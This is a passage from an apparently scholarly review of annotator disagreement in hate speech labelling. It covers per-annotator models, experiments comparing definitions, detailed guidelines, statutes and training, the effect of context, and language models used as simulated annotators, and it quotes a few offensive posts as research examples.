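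Testing can change in the same way. Suppose one program gives this post a probability of 0.45 and another gives it 0.05. Both predict "not hateful", which matches the majority label, but the first is much closer to what the ten annotators thought. Plank complains that most papers on learning from disagreement still test their methods against hard labels, which can't detect this difference.

A distribution still doesn't show who disagreed. The four annotators who objected to the post might have been the only older people in the group. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that older adults' views on ageing can differ from those of crowd workers, who tend to be younger. Anonymous individual labels would show whether the same four people also objected to other jokes about age. Information about their backgrounds could show why, but it is harder to publish without revealing who they are.

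Keeping disagreement also requires more annotators. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of votes on each sentence became stable at about 15 annotators, and Cabitza and colleagues suggest at least 12 for a yes-or-no question when the majority needs to be statistically significant. Most of the abuse datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had five or fewer. With three annotators, the share who call a post hateful can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so replacing one person can change it by a third.

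Perspectivists also propose discarding some labels. Aroyo and Welty first set aside the least clear sentences, then discard the work of annotators who consistently disagree with the crowd and generally agree with no other annotator. They report that such checks identify low-quality annotators with more than 90% effectiveness. An annotator who agrees with nobody is probably careless if the task is medical relation extraction, but might be the only member of the targeted group if the task is hate speech annotation. The check could then remove the view that perspectivists most want to keep.

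### Whether models improve

A program can learn to predict each annotator's labels separately instead of learning a distribution. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built such a model from BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers that other programs can use to classify it. Their model uses BERT for all annotators but has a separate output for each one, trained on that person's labels, so it can predict how each annotator would label a new post. A majority vote over the predictions gives a single answer if one is needed.

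They tested the model on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The model with separate outputs predicted the majority label with an F1 score of 0.595, compared with 0.573 for an ordinary model trained on majority labels. Training took about 22 minutes instead of 20.5. When the new model labelled a post hateful, the majority of annotators agreed 59% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary model, but it found only 60% of the hateful posts, compared with 69%. It also misclassified "It's OK to be a Nazi!!" because only 44% of its outputs labelled the post hateful, although every annotator had.

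Results on a second dataset, Reddit comments labelled for six emotions, were mixed. The new model scored higher than the ordinary one on two emotions and lower on four. When the researchers removed 29 of the 82 annotators because they had supplied too few labels, it scored higher on four and lower on two, and the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. Separate outputs need many labels per person, which is a drawback if the people with unusual perspectives also labelled least.

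The model did better at predicting where annotators would disagree. On hate speech and in nearly every test on emotions, the spread of its outputs matched real disagreement more closely than standard measures of model confidence did. This supports a narrower version of the third claim: individual labels can help a model recognise contested posts, even where they do little to improve its accuracy on the majority label.

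Plank's assessment in 2022 was similarly cautious. Learning directly from separate labels had shown more promise for images than for language, and evidence for language was scarce. Researchers have since published many more methods. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, surveyed more than 110 works and sorted the models into three families:

- **Latent-truth models** assume that each item has one hidden correct label and estimate how reliable each annotator is.
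- **Task-based models** treat each annotator as a separate prediction task, as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues do.
- **Embedding-based models** represent each annotator as a set of numbers learned from that person's labels, which makes it practical to include thousands of people who each labelled only a few items.

Xu and Jurgens find that the field has moved from predicting one correct label to predicting the labels of individual annotators, then of groups, and most recently the whole distribution of labels, though few works do this last. The most successful models share information across annotators, which can help them predict the labels of people who have annotated little. Intermediate designs also exist; *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), for example, clusters annotators by how much they agree. Xu and Jurgens selected papers for their methods and did not rerun the models on common data,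 so their survey is better evidence that the field has changed direction than that the newer models perform better.

Xu and Jurgens point out that most models explain disagreement by differences between annotators and rarely represent the task, including how the instructions were worded. Suppose half the annotators of a dataset assume that a vague definition protects refugees and half assume that it doesn't. A model could learn these assumptions as two perspectives, even though one extra sentence in the guidelines might have removed the difference. Xu and Jurgens acknowledge that recorded disagreement can mix perspectives with confusion and fatigue. Better predictions don't show that a model has learned perspectives, because it can also learn a person's habitual misreading. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) notes that gains in this field often come from individual annotators' behaviour rather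 than patterns shared by demographic groups, which makes it harder to treat one annotator as a representative of a community.

### A moderation system must still decide

Supporters of guidelines can object that a platform must either remove a post such as "I hate boomers" or leave it up, even when annotators disagree about it. If the program must give one answer, keeping ten answers in the data may seem to postpone the choice at extra cost.

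Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues reply that postponing the choice is useful. Their model combines annotators' predicted labels only at the last step, so a platform can change how it combines them without relabeling or retraining. An international platform could, for example, give more weight to annotators whose values resemble those of local users. Jury Learning makes the choice explicit because it requires the operator to specify whose votes should count.

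The platform could also send posts with high uncertainty to human moderators and let the model handle the rest. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measure uncertainty by multiplying the share of the model's outputs that call a post hateful by the share that do not. The maximum is 0.25, and a post that splits the outputs six to four scores 0.24. On the Gab data, average uncertainty was 0.049 when the model matched the annotators' majority and 0.170 when it did not, although the model also made some errors with little uncertainty.

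Disagreement can be useful to a system that has to make decisions, but the system still needs a written policy. Moderators who receive the contested posts have to apply the same standard to all of them. Someone must also choose the weights, the jury or the level of uncertainty that triggers a review. Those choices are as political as choosing a definition, and users may find a predicted vote harder to challenge than a published rule.

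If annotators report only whether they personally find a post hateful, a platform cannot establish from their answers, however it combines them, whether the post contains a threat against a group listed in its policy. It would have to ask that question separately. The opinions could still show how many people, and which people, disagree with a decision made under the policy.

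## Experiments that gave annotators different instructions

Aroyo and Welty agree with supporters of detailed guidelines on one point: more precise instructions make annotators agree more. Researchers can test this by having groups of annotators label the same posts under different instructions. If they assign people to the groups at random, a large difference in agreement probably comes from the instructions rather than the people.

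Ross and colleagues gave annotators different instructions for labeling hate speech and found no consistent gain in agreement. Röttger and colleagues found a very large gain in a similar experiment. The results may differ because the guidance that Ross and colleagues tested was only two sentences long.

### A short definition

While building a collection of German tweets about the refugee crisis, Ross and colleagues ran a trial in which six annotators rated 469 tweets. The annotators agreed very little. Group discussions afterwards pointed to considerable ambiguity in existing definitions of hate speech. The annotators' backgrounds and the wording of the question may also have contributed to the disagreement.

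The researchers then gathered 13,766 tweets by searching for ten hashtags that people can use as insults, such as #Rapefugees. They removed replies, near-duplicates, tweets with links or pictures, and tweets that were hard to understand, which left 541. Two of the six researchers labelled each tweet, and their agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38.

All six knew the published definitions, but these differ, and researchers who know them all may still apply different ones. One definition covers abusive speech that targets group characteristics, another includes any tweet that uses a sexist or racial slur, and Twitter's rule covers direct attacks, threats and the promotion of violence.

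In the survey described earlier, Ross and colleagues tested whether seeing a single definition helps by randomly assigning participants to see Twitter's rule (25 people) or no definition (31). The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the definition had no effect.

| Question | With definition | Without definition | p |
|---|---|---|---|
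| Is the tweet hate speech? | 32.6% yes | 40.3% yes | 0.26 |
| Should Twitter ban it? | 32.6% yes | 17.6% yes | 0.01 |
| How offensive is it (1 to 6)? | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

Only the answers about banning differed clearly between the two groups, and that difference remains significant after correcting for testing three questions. Participants who saw Twitter's rule nearly always wanted a ban when they called a tweet hate speech, and their answers to the two questions differed in only 18 of 500 cases. Participants who did not see the rule recommended a ban less than half as often as they identified hate speech.

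The rule changed what people recommended, but it did not consistently make them agree more. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the three questions and both groups. Combined with the shares in the table, these values imply that two participants from the same group gave the same answer about hate speech for 60% to 69% of tweets, compared with the 52% to 56% expected by chance. A rarer label can't have masked a gain in agreement on the banning question, because the share of bans nearly doubled, and a more even split tends to raise alpha.

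The definition also had little effect on which tweets people considered hateful. For each tweet, Ross and colleagues calculated the share of each group that called it hate speech, and the two groups' shares had a correlation of 0.895. They interpret this as a sign that both groups were judging the same underlying thing. Alternatively, the definition may have given participants little help with the decisions they found hard. For example, all the tweets were about refugees, but Twitter's list of protected characteristics did not mention refugee status.

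The experiment was a controlled comparison, but it tested only one definition, and with only 20 tweets it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Ross and colleagues still called for more detailed instructions and planned a new scheme with "clear-cut criteria".

### Detailed guidelines

Röttger and colleagues compared a short definition with detailed guidelines. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's crowdwork site, Mechanical Turk, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Each group had ten men and ten women, because the researchers expected more disagreement between men and women than within either gender. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets in the same order.

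The researchers chose difficult tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. The original annotators had labelled 100 of them hateful and 100 not hateful, each by two votes to one.

The groups received different instructions:

- **Opinion group:** annotators gave their own view, as in descriptive annotation.
- **Short-definition group:** annotators decided whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, using only the one-sentence definition described earlier.
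- **Detailed-guidelines group:** annotators answered the same question about criteria, with a link to full guidelines.

The short-definition group makes it possible to tell whether a difference between the other groups came from the guidelines or from asking annotators about criteria instead of their feelings.

| Group | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
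| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Pairs of annotators disagreed about 26% of the time in the opinion group, 28% in the short-definition group and 6% in the detailed-guidelines group, so detailed guidelines eliminated roughly three quarters of the disagreement. If 3 out of 20 people dissented on every post, pairs would disagree 27% of the time, close to the average in the opinion and short-definition groups. If only one person dissented, pairs would disagree 10% of the time, which is still more than in the detailed-guidelines group.

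Röttger and colleagues recalculated agreement on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to test whether chance could explain the gain. The difference between the opinion group and the detailed-guidelines group was significant (p < 0.001).

A change in the balance of labels could also have affected kappa, and the published figures are enough to check this. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives chance agreement:

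chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For the detailed-guidelines group, this is (0.9372 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.715. With two labels, chance agreement is also p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of the rarer label. Solving for p gives 17%, because 0.172² + 0.828² is 0.715. The same calculation for the other groups gives these results:

| Group | Chance agreement | Share of rarer label | Chance that a second annotator also gives the rarer label |
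|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 0.674 | 20.5% | 36% |
| Short definition | 0.676 | 20.3% | 32% |
| Detailed guidelines | 0.715 | 17.2% | 82% |

The balance of labels was almost the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the gain. If anything, the small difference slightly lowered the detailed-guidelines group's kappa, which would have been 0.81 with the opinion group's balance. Each label's share is inferred from rounded figures, but rounding could move it by only about half a percentage point. The calculation can't show which label was rarer, though it was presumably "hateful".

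The last column shows how much the detailed guidelines increased agreement. When an annotator in the opinion group gave a post the rarer label, a second annotator from that group would have done the same only about a third of the time, compared with about four times out of five in the detailed-guidelines group.

Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, concludes that annotators with only a short definition tend to apply their own views, just as the opinion group did. The two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger therefore argues against the explanation that agreement was low in both groups because crowdworkers clicked at random to finish quickly. Random clicking would have led to disagreements on different posts in each group.

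The group with detailed guidelines mostly agreed about these posts, although it read the same texts without any extra context. Written rules were therefore usually enough to settle how to label them, even if the overlap arose because the posts were ambiguous to everyone.

Both experiments therefore suggest that short definitions do not reliably improve agreement between annotators. Alpha did not consistently improve when Ross and colleagues showed people Twitter's rule, and kappa was no higher in Röttger and colleagues' short-definition group than in the opinion group. Only detailed guidelines produced a large gain, and Ross and colleagues did not test them. The experiments differed in language, platform rules and type of participant, so their shared result is unlikely to be a quirk of one design.

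### What else might explain the gain

Röttger and colleagues call their experiment illustrative. It tested only one set of guidelines, so we can't assume that long guidelines usually have the same effect. Other detailed guidelines have worked less well, including those that Ruggeri and colleagues gave their annotators.

The choice of tweets probably made the gain larger, because earlier annotators had disagreed about every post and so there was plenty of disagreement to remove. Röttger and colleagues point out that annotators can agree very closely on a dataset of clear hate and clear non-hate even with minimal guidelines. Detailed guidelines could improve agreement only slightly on such a dataset. A typical dataset mixes clear and difficult posts, so the average gain would probably be smaller than in this experiment, even if the guidelines helped just as much with the difficult ones.

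The detailed guidelines, unlike the short definition, also told annotators to disregard whether they personally found a post hateful and said that the researchers wanted "objective judgments". Some of the rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 may therefore come from asking people to set their feelings aside rather than from the guidelines' length.

That request seems unlikely to account for most of the gain. Annotators given the one-sentence definition must still decide what is "abusive" and who is protected, and they will often disagree, however objective they try to be. But measuring how much the request contributes would require another group that received the short definition and the request but no guidelines.

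The short definition was also easier to see, because it was in the prompt while the detailed guidelines were behind a link. Some annotators may have opened the link only once or not at all, in which case the experiment understates the effect of guidelines when people consult them. Dropout could have had the opposite effect. Annotators were free to withdraw, and if more of them did so when they saw a long document, those who stayed may have been unusually diligent.

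### Replacing one judgment with two

*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (Hou, 2024) provides more evidence linking detailed criteria to higher agreement, but not from a controlled comparison. Many annotators label casual swearing and African American English as offensive even when the text attacks nobody. To prevent this, Hou defines a text as toxic only if it has both aggression and direction, where direction means that the text explicitly targets someone other than the writer.

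Annotators calculate an aggression score from a list of features. Each type of aggressive expression, such as an insulting noun or adjective, adds 1 point, however many examples of that type the text contains. Features that can intensify aggression, such as commands and rhetorical questions, add half a point each. If a text has no aggressive expression, its score is 0, whatever other features it has. A score up to 1 counts as mild aggression and anything higher as intense.

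The first two rows of the table are difficult tweets that Hou works through. The other two are invented examples that use expressions from the list.

| Text | Aggression score | Targets someone else? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer swears about their own situation | 1 | No | Not toxic |
| A remark in African American English about a woman's devotion to her boyfriend, with two words often used as slurs | 1 | No | Not toxic |
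| "You are stupid. Shut the door." | 1.5 | Yes | Toxic |
| "You must shut the door." | 0 | Makes no difference | Not toxic |

The two words in the second tweet are both nouns, so together they add only 1 point. The tweet is not labeled toxic because its direction is 0. An annotator without the rules might have called it offensive because of its vocabulary. The rules still require some judgment, because the tweet mentions another woman and the annotator has to decide that mentioning her is not an attack.

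Four graduate students labelled 400 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. Two simply answered whether each tweet was toxic or offensive, and two applied the criteria. Hou calculated agreement within each pair and between people from different pairs.

| Annotators compared | Agreement on toxicity | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two without criteria | 76.5% | 0.52 |
| The two with criteria | 92.5% | 0.75 |
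| One with and one without (four combinations) | 66% to 76% | 0.29 to 0.40 |

The gain in kappa from 0.52 to 0.75 can't be credited to the criteria alone. Hou chose a marketing student and a linguistics student for the pair without criteria, to imitate the mixed backgrounds of crowdworkers. Both annotators with criteria were linguistics students who received five hours of training, and one of them mentioned a group discussion that revealed other possible interpretations. Two people with similar education, training and a chance to talk might have agreed more under any instructions. With only two people in each condition, one unusually careful or careless annotator could also change the result considerably.

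The annotators' comments suggest how the criteria helped. One said that the scoring guide broke the task down to the level of words. An expression counted as aggressive if some people saw it that way, and it hardly mattered whether the writer used it unusually. Looking up an expression leaves less room for disagreement than judging the tone of a whole tweet. The same annotator found that scoring this way took a lot of time and effort.

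The annotators agreed on the level of aggression for 90.75% of tweets and on its direction for 91.5%. Kappa was 0.84 for level but only 0.59 for direction, mainly because one direction label was rare, at about 12% by the calculation used above. Direction still caused some trouble. The annotator who had found the scoring helpful thought direction was straightforward until the group discussion, while the other said that some tweets could go either way, partly because a tweet can contain several sentences.

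Hou also gave the task to two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without criteria, GPT-4's kappa with the two annotators who also had no criteria was 0.20 and 0.28. With criteria, its kappa with the two trained annotators was 0.53 and 0.61. GPT-3.5's kappa rose less, from 0.31 and 0.35 to 0.40 with both trained annotators. Only the human annotators took part in the training and discussion, so the models' higher agreement suggests that the written criteria had some effect of their own. This evidence is only partial, because the human annotators changed as well as the models' prompts.

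Hou also compared the annotators' labels with the original ones, but the result is too odd to support much of a conclusion about the new criteria. Kappa was slightly negative for all four annotators, between −0.04 and −0.09, although the two with criteria matched 75% and 77% of the original labels. Hou attributes the mismatch to differences in how people labelled the data, including the use of majority votes. Different instructions don't seem enough to explain it, because the pair without criteria answered a question meant to imitate the original task, and people who read the same openly offensive tweets should normally agree more often than chance.

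The low agreement between annotators with and without criteria is more informative, because two groups can each agree internally while applying different standards. The criteria appear to have changed which tweets counted as toxic as well as how consistently people labelled them. The share of the rarer label fell from roughly 40% without criteria to under 20% with them. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, that share barely changed.

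This also happens between published datasets. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), which introduces the MaNeCo corpus, cites an earlier finding that some messages count as hate speech under Waseem and Hovy's guidelines but as merely derogatory and offensive under Nobata and colleagues' guidelines. This contradiction would remain even if each project had a high kappa.

*Annotating for Hate Speech* also describes a pilot in which annotators used either a single yes-or-no label for hate speech or a scheme with several layers. Agreement appeared higher with the layered scheme. Like Hou's results, this suggests that dividing a broad judgment into narrower ones helps. But in both comparisons the researchers introduced narrower questions and fuller explanations together, so their effects can't be separated.

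### Changing the question for simulated annotators

*Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction* (Heineking, 2024) kept the annotators constant and changed only their instructions. The annotators were ten versions of one language model, Flan-T5, each told to imagine being a person with a particular social background. They answered a yes-or-no question about abuse for each of 10,000 passages from stories on Archive of Our Own, a website for fiction based on popular films, books and music.

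Heineking used three types of prompt:

- **General:** the model imagined someone who had experienced abuse, personally or in their family, and decided whether anything in the passage could be associated with that experience and required a warning.
- **Category-specific:** the prompt was the same but named a category, such as emotional abuse.
- **Prescriptive:** the model no longer imagined past abuse. It decided whether the passage contained acts or consequences of the named category, with a list of examples such as humiliation, gaslighting and social isolation.

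For emotional, physical and sexual abuse, the simulated annotators agreed most when given the prescriptive prompt. Heineking reports gains over the other two prompts of between 3.4 and 5.8 in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is a large effect.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. Cohen's *d* shows how large a gain is relative to the variation between pairs of annotators, and ten versions of one model may vary very little. If kappa differed by only about 0.01 from pair to pair, a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 would give a *d* of 5. The very small p-values are also less impressive than they look, because the 45 pairs formed by ten simulated annotators are not independent. Each annotator belongs to nine of them.

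The experiment changed only the prompt and kept the model, profiles and passages the same, but it is weak evidence about people. Heineking cites Beck and colleagues (2024), who could not consistently reproduce human labels by giving models social profiles, and leaves a test with human annotators to future work. A model may give more uniform answers under a prescriptive prompt because its assigned background has less influence on the answers, but people can't put aside their actual backgrounds as easily.

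The prescriptive prompt also removed the imagined experience, replaced a question about warnings with one about content, and added examples. Any of these changes could have increased agreement.

The comparison between the general and category-specific prompts is much cleaner, because only the name of the category changed. Agreement still rose for all three categories, with a *d* of 1.5 for emotional abuse, 2.8 for physical abuse and 3.5 for sexual abuse. At least for the simulated annotators, asking a narrower question increased agreement without any rules or examples.

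No experiment described here isolates the effect of length or worked examples on human annotators. Röttger and colleagues had no group between the one-sentence definition and the full guidelines, so their result can't show whether annotators needed fuller definitions, rules for difficult cases, examples or all of them. Length alone is unlikely to reduce disagreement, because a long list of criteria can still depend on words as vague as Talat and Hovy's "problematic".

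Researchers could separate the effects of rules and examples by extending Röttger and colleagues' design. Every group would receive the short definition and the request to disregard personal feelings. One group would receive nothing else, one would also receive rules, one examples, and one both. All groups would label the same posts, only some of which would resemble the examples. If examples helped only with similar posts, annotators would probably be copying the nearest example, and a project would need new examples whenever its material changed. If examples also helped with unfamiliar posts, a page of well-chosen ones might achieve much of what a manual does, with far less training and time.

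## How far law, training and revision raise agreement

Crowdworkers who read a document once get relatively little guidance. A project can also ask people with legal training to apply a statute, split the decision into separate questions, train annotators over several rounds, or rewrite the rules wherever annotators disagree. These methods all cost more than handing out a manual, and they don't reliably produce high agreement.

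### Applying a statute

A hate speech law can serve as an annotation guideline, one whose wording legislators have debated and courts have interpreted. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law to judge whether each of 100 English tweets was prosecutable hate speech under the law of each of three countries, Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. The three annotators read the laws in English translation. The tweets came from HatEval, a dataset about hostility to immigrants and women, and crowdworkers had already labelled all of them hateful.

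| Law | Average Cohen's kappa | Tweets all three experts called prosecutable | Two experts | One expert | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 58 |
| United Kingdom | 0.43 | 8 | 11 | 22 | 59 |

The counts imply that the experts answered "prosecutable" about 25% of the time under both Greek and Italian law, so the rarity of the label doesn't explain the low score for Greek law. When one expert considered a tweet prosecutable under Greek law, another did so 37% of the time, compared with 57% under Italian law and 51% under UK law. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the equivalent figure was 36% for annotators who gave their own opinions and 82% for those with detailed guidelines. The tweets were different, so the comparison is rough, but none of the statutes produced agreement close to that achieved with the detailed guidelines.

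Korre and colleagues had no group that judged the tweets without a statute, so their study can't show whether the laws raised or lowered agreement. With only three annotators, one person also makes a large difference. The criminology student and the European law graduate had a kappa of 0.59 with each other for Italian law and 0.61 for UK law, while the doctoral candidate's kappas with them ranged from 0.30 to 0.39. In a majority vote, they would therefore have tended to overrule the doctoral candidate, the only annotator who specialised in criminal law.

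Much of the disagreement concerned incitement. Korre and colleagues say the main criterion for liability is incitement to violence against people because of a characteristic such as race or religion. The experts found it hard to judge from a single tweet whether it could have that effect. They also had to separate hate speech from insult and defamation. They spent about three hours reading the laws and seven hours judging the tweets, and had to study further legal material. If they chose different material, they weren't all working from the same instructions.

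One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought that a call for deportation did not necessarily reflect racial motives. The third considered the tweet's timing, the political climate and the reference to a wall on the US-Mexico border, and judged it prosecutable. The three differed over what evidence they could use, so they may have agreed completely about what the law prohibits. Korre and colleagues conclude that guidelines should state whether annotators may consider political background. Such a rule would remove one source of disagreement, but annotators who considered the background would still have to decide whether the tweet incites anything.

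Courts can hear evidence about the speaker, the audience and the circumstances, and a higher court can correct their decisions, whereas an annotator has only one line of text. A statute that is a reasonable basis for trials can therefore be a poor annotation manual, unless someone adds rules about what annotators should assume when the evidence is missing.

### Dividing the decision into questions

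Zufall and colleagues (2022) based separate annotation questions on the European Union's 2008 framework decision on racism and xenophobia, which requires member states to punish incitement to hatred or violence. For each German post, annotators identified the group it referred to and the type of punishable conduct it involved. According to Korre and colleagues, agreement (kappa) was 0.52 to 0.70 on the target group and type of conduct, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether the post was punishable.

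Some drop in agreement is likely even if the final label, punishability, requires no further judgment, so the drop alone doesn't show that punishability is the hardest thing to judge. Suppose a post is punishable only if the answer to each of two questions is "yes". Two annotators each answer "yes" for 30% of posts on each question, with a kappa of 0.60, and their answers to one question are unrelated to their answers to the other. Each annotator will then call 9% of posts punishable. They will agree on 91% of posts, but kappa for the final label will be only 0.47. If kappa for each question is 0.52, kappa for the label will be 0.39. Kappa falls because disagreement about either question can cause disagreement about the label, and the label is rarer than a "yes" to either question. Much of the drop that Korre and colleagues report could have arisen this way.

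In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had annotators label German comments under political parties' TikTok videos, first with one question and then with two, using the same written guidelines. In a pilot, ten crowdworkers answered whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and Fleiss' kappa was only 0.175. The researchers found that the annotators were inconsistent about where criticism of immigration policy becomes hostility to immigrants. The main study asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as anti-immigrant if both answers were "yes". Krippendorff's alpha for this label was 0.49 on 200 comments that six annotators labelled and 0.43 on 950 that three labelled.

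The extra question can't account for all of the improvement. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight new annotators for the main study and excluded two after a qualifying round. One had failed the attention checks, and the other had passed them but agreed very little with the rest about negative portrayals (average kappa 0.13). Excluding the person who disagrees most usually raises agreement, whatever the instructions.

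Asking two questions did show where annotators disagreed. Alpha was 0.57 and 0.59 for whether a comment referred to immigrants, but 0.49 and 0.43 for whether it portrayed them negatively. All six annotators agreed that the comment "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians" (the AfD is a German party) referred to immigrants, but they split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively.

The guidelines themselves may have caused some of this disagreement. The question about negative portrayal mentions demands for stricter borders, but the list of reasons for answering "yes" leaves them out, so annotators had some support for either answer. Pairs of annotators gave the same final label to comments about border control only 61% of the time, though this figure is uncertain because there were just 13 such comments.

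The same guidelines are much clearer about deportation. They list "deportation rhetoric" as a reason to answer "yes", so an annotator could label "Deport them all!" without considering racial motives or the likely effect on readers. Hakimi and colleagues could make the rule this simple because they weren't asking whether anyone had committed a crime.

### Training until annotators agree

Some projects train annotators until their agreement reaches a set level. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators for each language or country had to follow extensive guidelines strictly. Before they started, they labelled 100 posts from existing hate speech datasets, repeating the exercise until their agreement (alpha) reached 0.7.

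A score reached in this way can't isolate the effect of the guidelines, because annotators may learn things between rounds that aren't in the document. Luck can also raise the final score, because each team stops as soon as its score is high enough. Suppose a team's true alpha is 0.65 and its scores on different samples of 100 posts vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.06. Even if the team learns nothing, it has a 20% chance of scoring at least 0.7 in any one round and a 60% chance of doing so at least once in four rounds. A new team's first score with the final guidelines would avoid both problems.

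Agreement in a pilot may not last in the main task either. Tonneau and colleagues took their pilot posts from hate speech datasets, but on average only 0.7% of the tweets in their random sample were hateful. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets in the main task. The other 6.6% is more than nine times the share of tweets labelled hateful. The overall agreement rate doesn't show how well annotators agreed about hate speech, because it would barely change whether they agreed on every hateful tweet or split two to one on all of them.

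Several rounds of training don't guarantee high agreement. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025), six students received detailed instructions and three rounds of training. Their alpha was 0.56 for toxicity and 0.66 for which social group a text targeted. Almost half the texts were toxic, so the lower alpha for toxicity can't be explained by toxic texts being rare.

Atil and colleagues deliberately hired students from different backgrounds, which may have limited agreement. Their definition of toxicity also left a lot to individual judgment. It included abusive language, which they defined partly as content with "inappropriate words", although they recognised that a swear word can be part of a compliment. Students had to decide when a word was inappropriate, and more training would help only if it settled how to make that decision.

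### Rewriting rules after disagreements

Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, used disagreements to find gaps in their guidelines. Seven annotators, whom the researchers had trained in person, wrote German texts designed to make a hate speech detector fail. A second annotator checked each label. In the first round, kappa was 0.83, with 208 disagreements over about 2,200 texts. Many of them came from three problems, which the researchers then addressed:

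- **Migrants:** annotators were unsure whether migrants from countries such as the United States and France counted as protected. The revised rule protects only migrant groups with a history of marginalisation or discrimination in German-speaking countries.
- **Quoted hate speech:** some texts quoted hateful remarks without indicating whether the author approved of them. Annotators now had to include a hint of the author's attitude.
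- **Unspecified targets:** some texts called for violence without naming a group. The revised rule counts them as hate speech if the wording indicates that the target is a marginalised group.

An expert then corrected the labels from the first round to match the revised rules.

The rule about migrants settles a question that annotators could not have answered by reading the texts more carefully. The solution for quotations changes the texts instead of the rule, which was possible only because the annotators wrote the texts themselves. A platform can't ask the author of a post to add a hint about what the post means.

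Agreement on new texts rose from an initial kappa of 0.83 to 0.99 for 138 texts in the second round, and was 0.89 for 160 texts in the fourth. The revised rules may have helped, but Goldzycher and colleagues think annotators also wrote clearer examples as the project went on. They had told annotators from the start to avoid borderline cases, so even the first texts were meant to be easy to classify.

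Annotators can also misapply a rule after the researchers have clarified it. In the third round, the annotators checked 3,227 newspaper sentences that the detector had flagged and labelled 87 of them hateful. An expert rejected 40 of those labels. All 40 came from one annotator, who had mainly counted hatred of unprotected groups as hate speech or treated reported hate speech as if the newspaper endorsed it. Both issues had already come up in the first round. More training for that annotator would probably have helped more than another revision of the guidelines. The expert checked only the sentences labelled hateful, so the annotators may also have missed some hateful sentences.

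### When the text lacks information

Most annotators of hate speech see a post without the conversation around it. *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022) tested how much this matters by keeping the annotators, guidelines and comments the same and changing only whether the annotators could see the discussion. Ten students labelled 10,759 English YouTube comments about COVID-19 as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent. Each student had already labelled about 52,000 comments in three languages.

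In the first round, annotators read complete discussion threads under a known video. Two weeks later, they saw comments one at a time, in random order. Two people labelled each comment in each round, and nobody labelled the same comment twice. Because the round with context came first, any benefit from practice would have made the effect of context look smaller.

Alpha was 0.035 higher on average with context. Eight of the ten annotators agreed more with the others when they had it, and a difference this consistent would be unlikely if context had no effect (p = 0.014). The gain was clearest for replies, which often depend on earlier messages. For comments that started a thread, seven annotators agreed more with context, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.084).

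Adding context improved agreement only slightly. Alpha differed by about 0.2 between the annotators who agreed most and least with the others, more than five times the average effect of context. Missing context therefore explains only a little of the disagreement among these annotators.

Context mattered much more for the few comments that might be violent. "Good time to disinfect the room with a bomb" appeared under a video of the US president meeting members of Congress. Both annotators who knew this labelled the comment violent, while both who saw only the comment labelled it acceptable. Across the dataset, 62 pairs of labels changed from acceptable without context to violent with it, and 23 changed the other way. Only 52 pairs were labelled violent both times.

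No definition of violence could have helped the annotators work out which room the comment meant, but a rule for what to do when unsure could still make them agree. Hakimi and colleagues included such a rule in one of their prompts, which instructed a language model to choose "not anti-immigrant" whenever a comment was ambiguous or sarcastic. People who followed a similar rule would probably agree more about the bomb comment, but they would agree on "acceptable", the label that annotators rejected once they saw the video.

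Context doesn't always bring agreement either. One comment said that the "deep state" was behind everything and needed to be "purged". Annotators who saw it alone split between "acceptable" and "offensive", while those who also saw the conspiracy-minded discussion around it split between "offensive" and "violent". The context led to harsher labels but left it unclear whether "purged" meant violence.

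### Comparing results across datasets

Papers often omit the details needed to compare many datasets and learn which guidelines work best. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from major language-processing conferences and a journal, published between 2018 and 2025. A language model extracted the details, and it matched the researchers' agreed answers about as well as two people matched each other. Papers stated the number of annotated items for 86.0% of tasks, but released guidelines for only 34.1% and reported training for 18.7%. The study also lists agreement values among the details that papers often omit.

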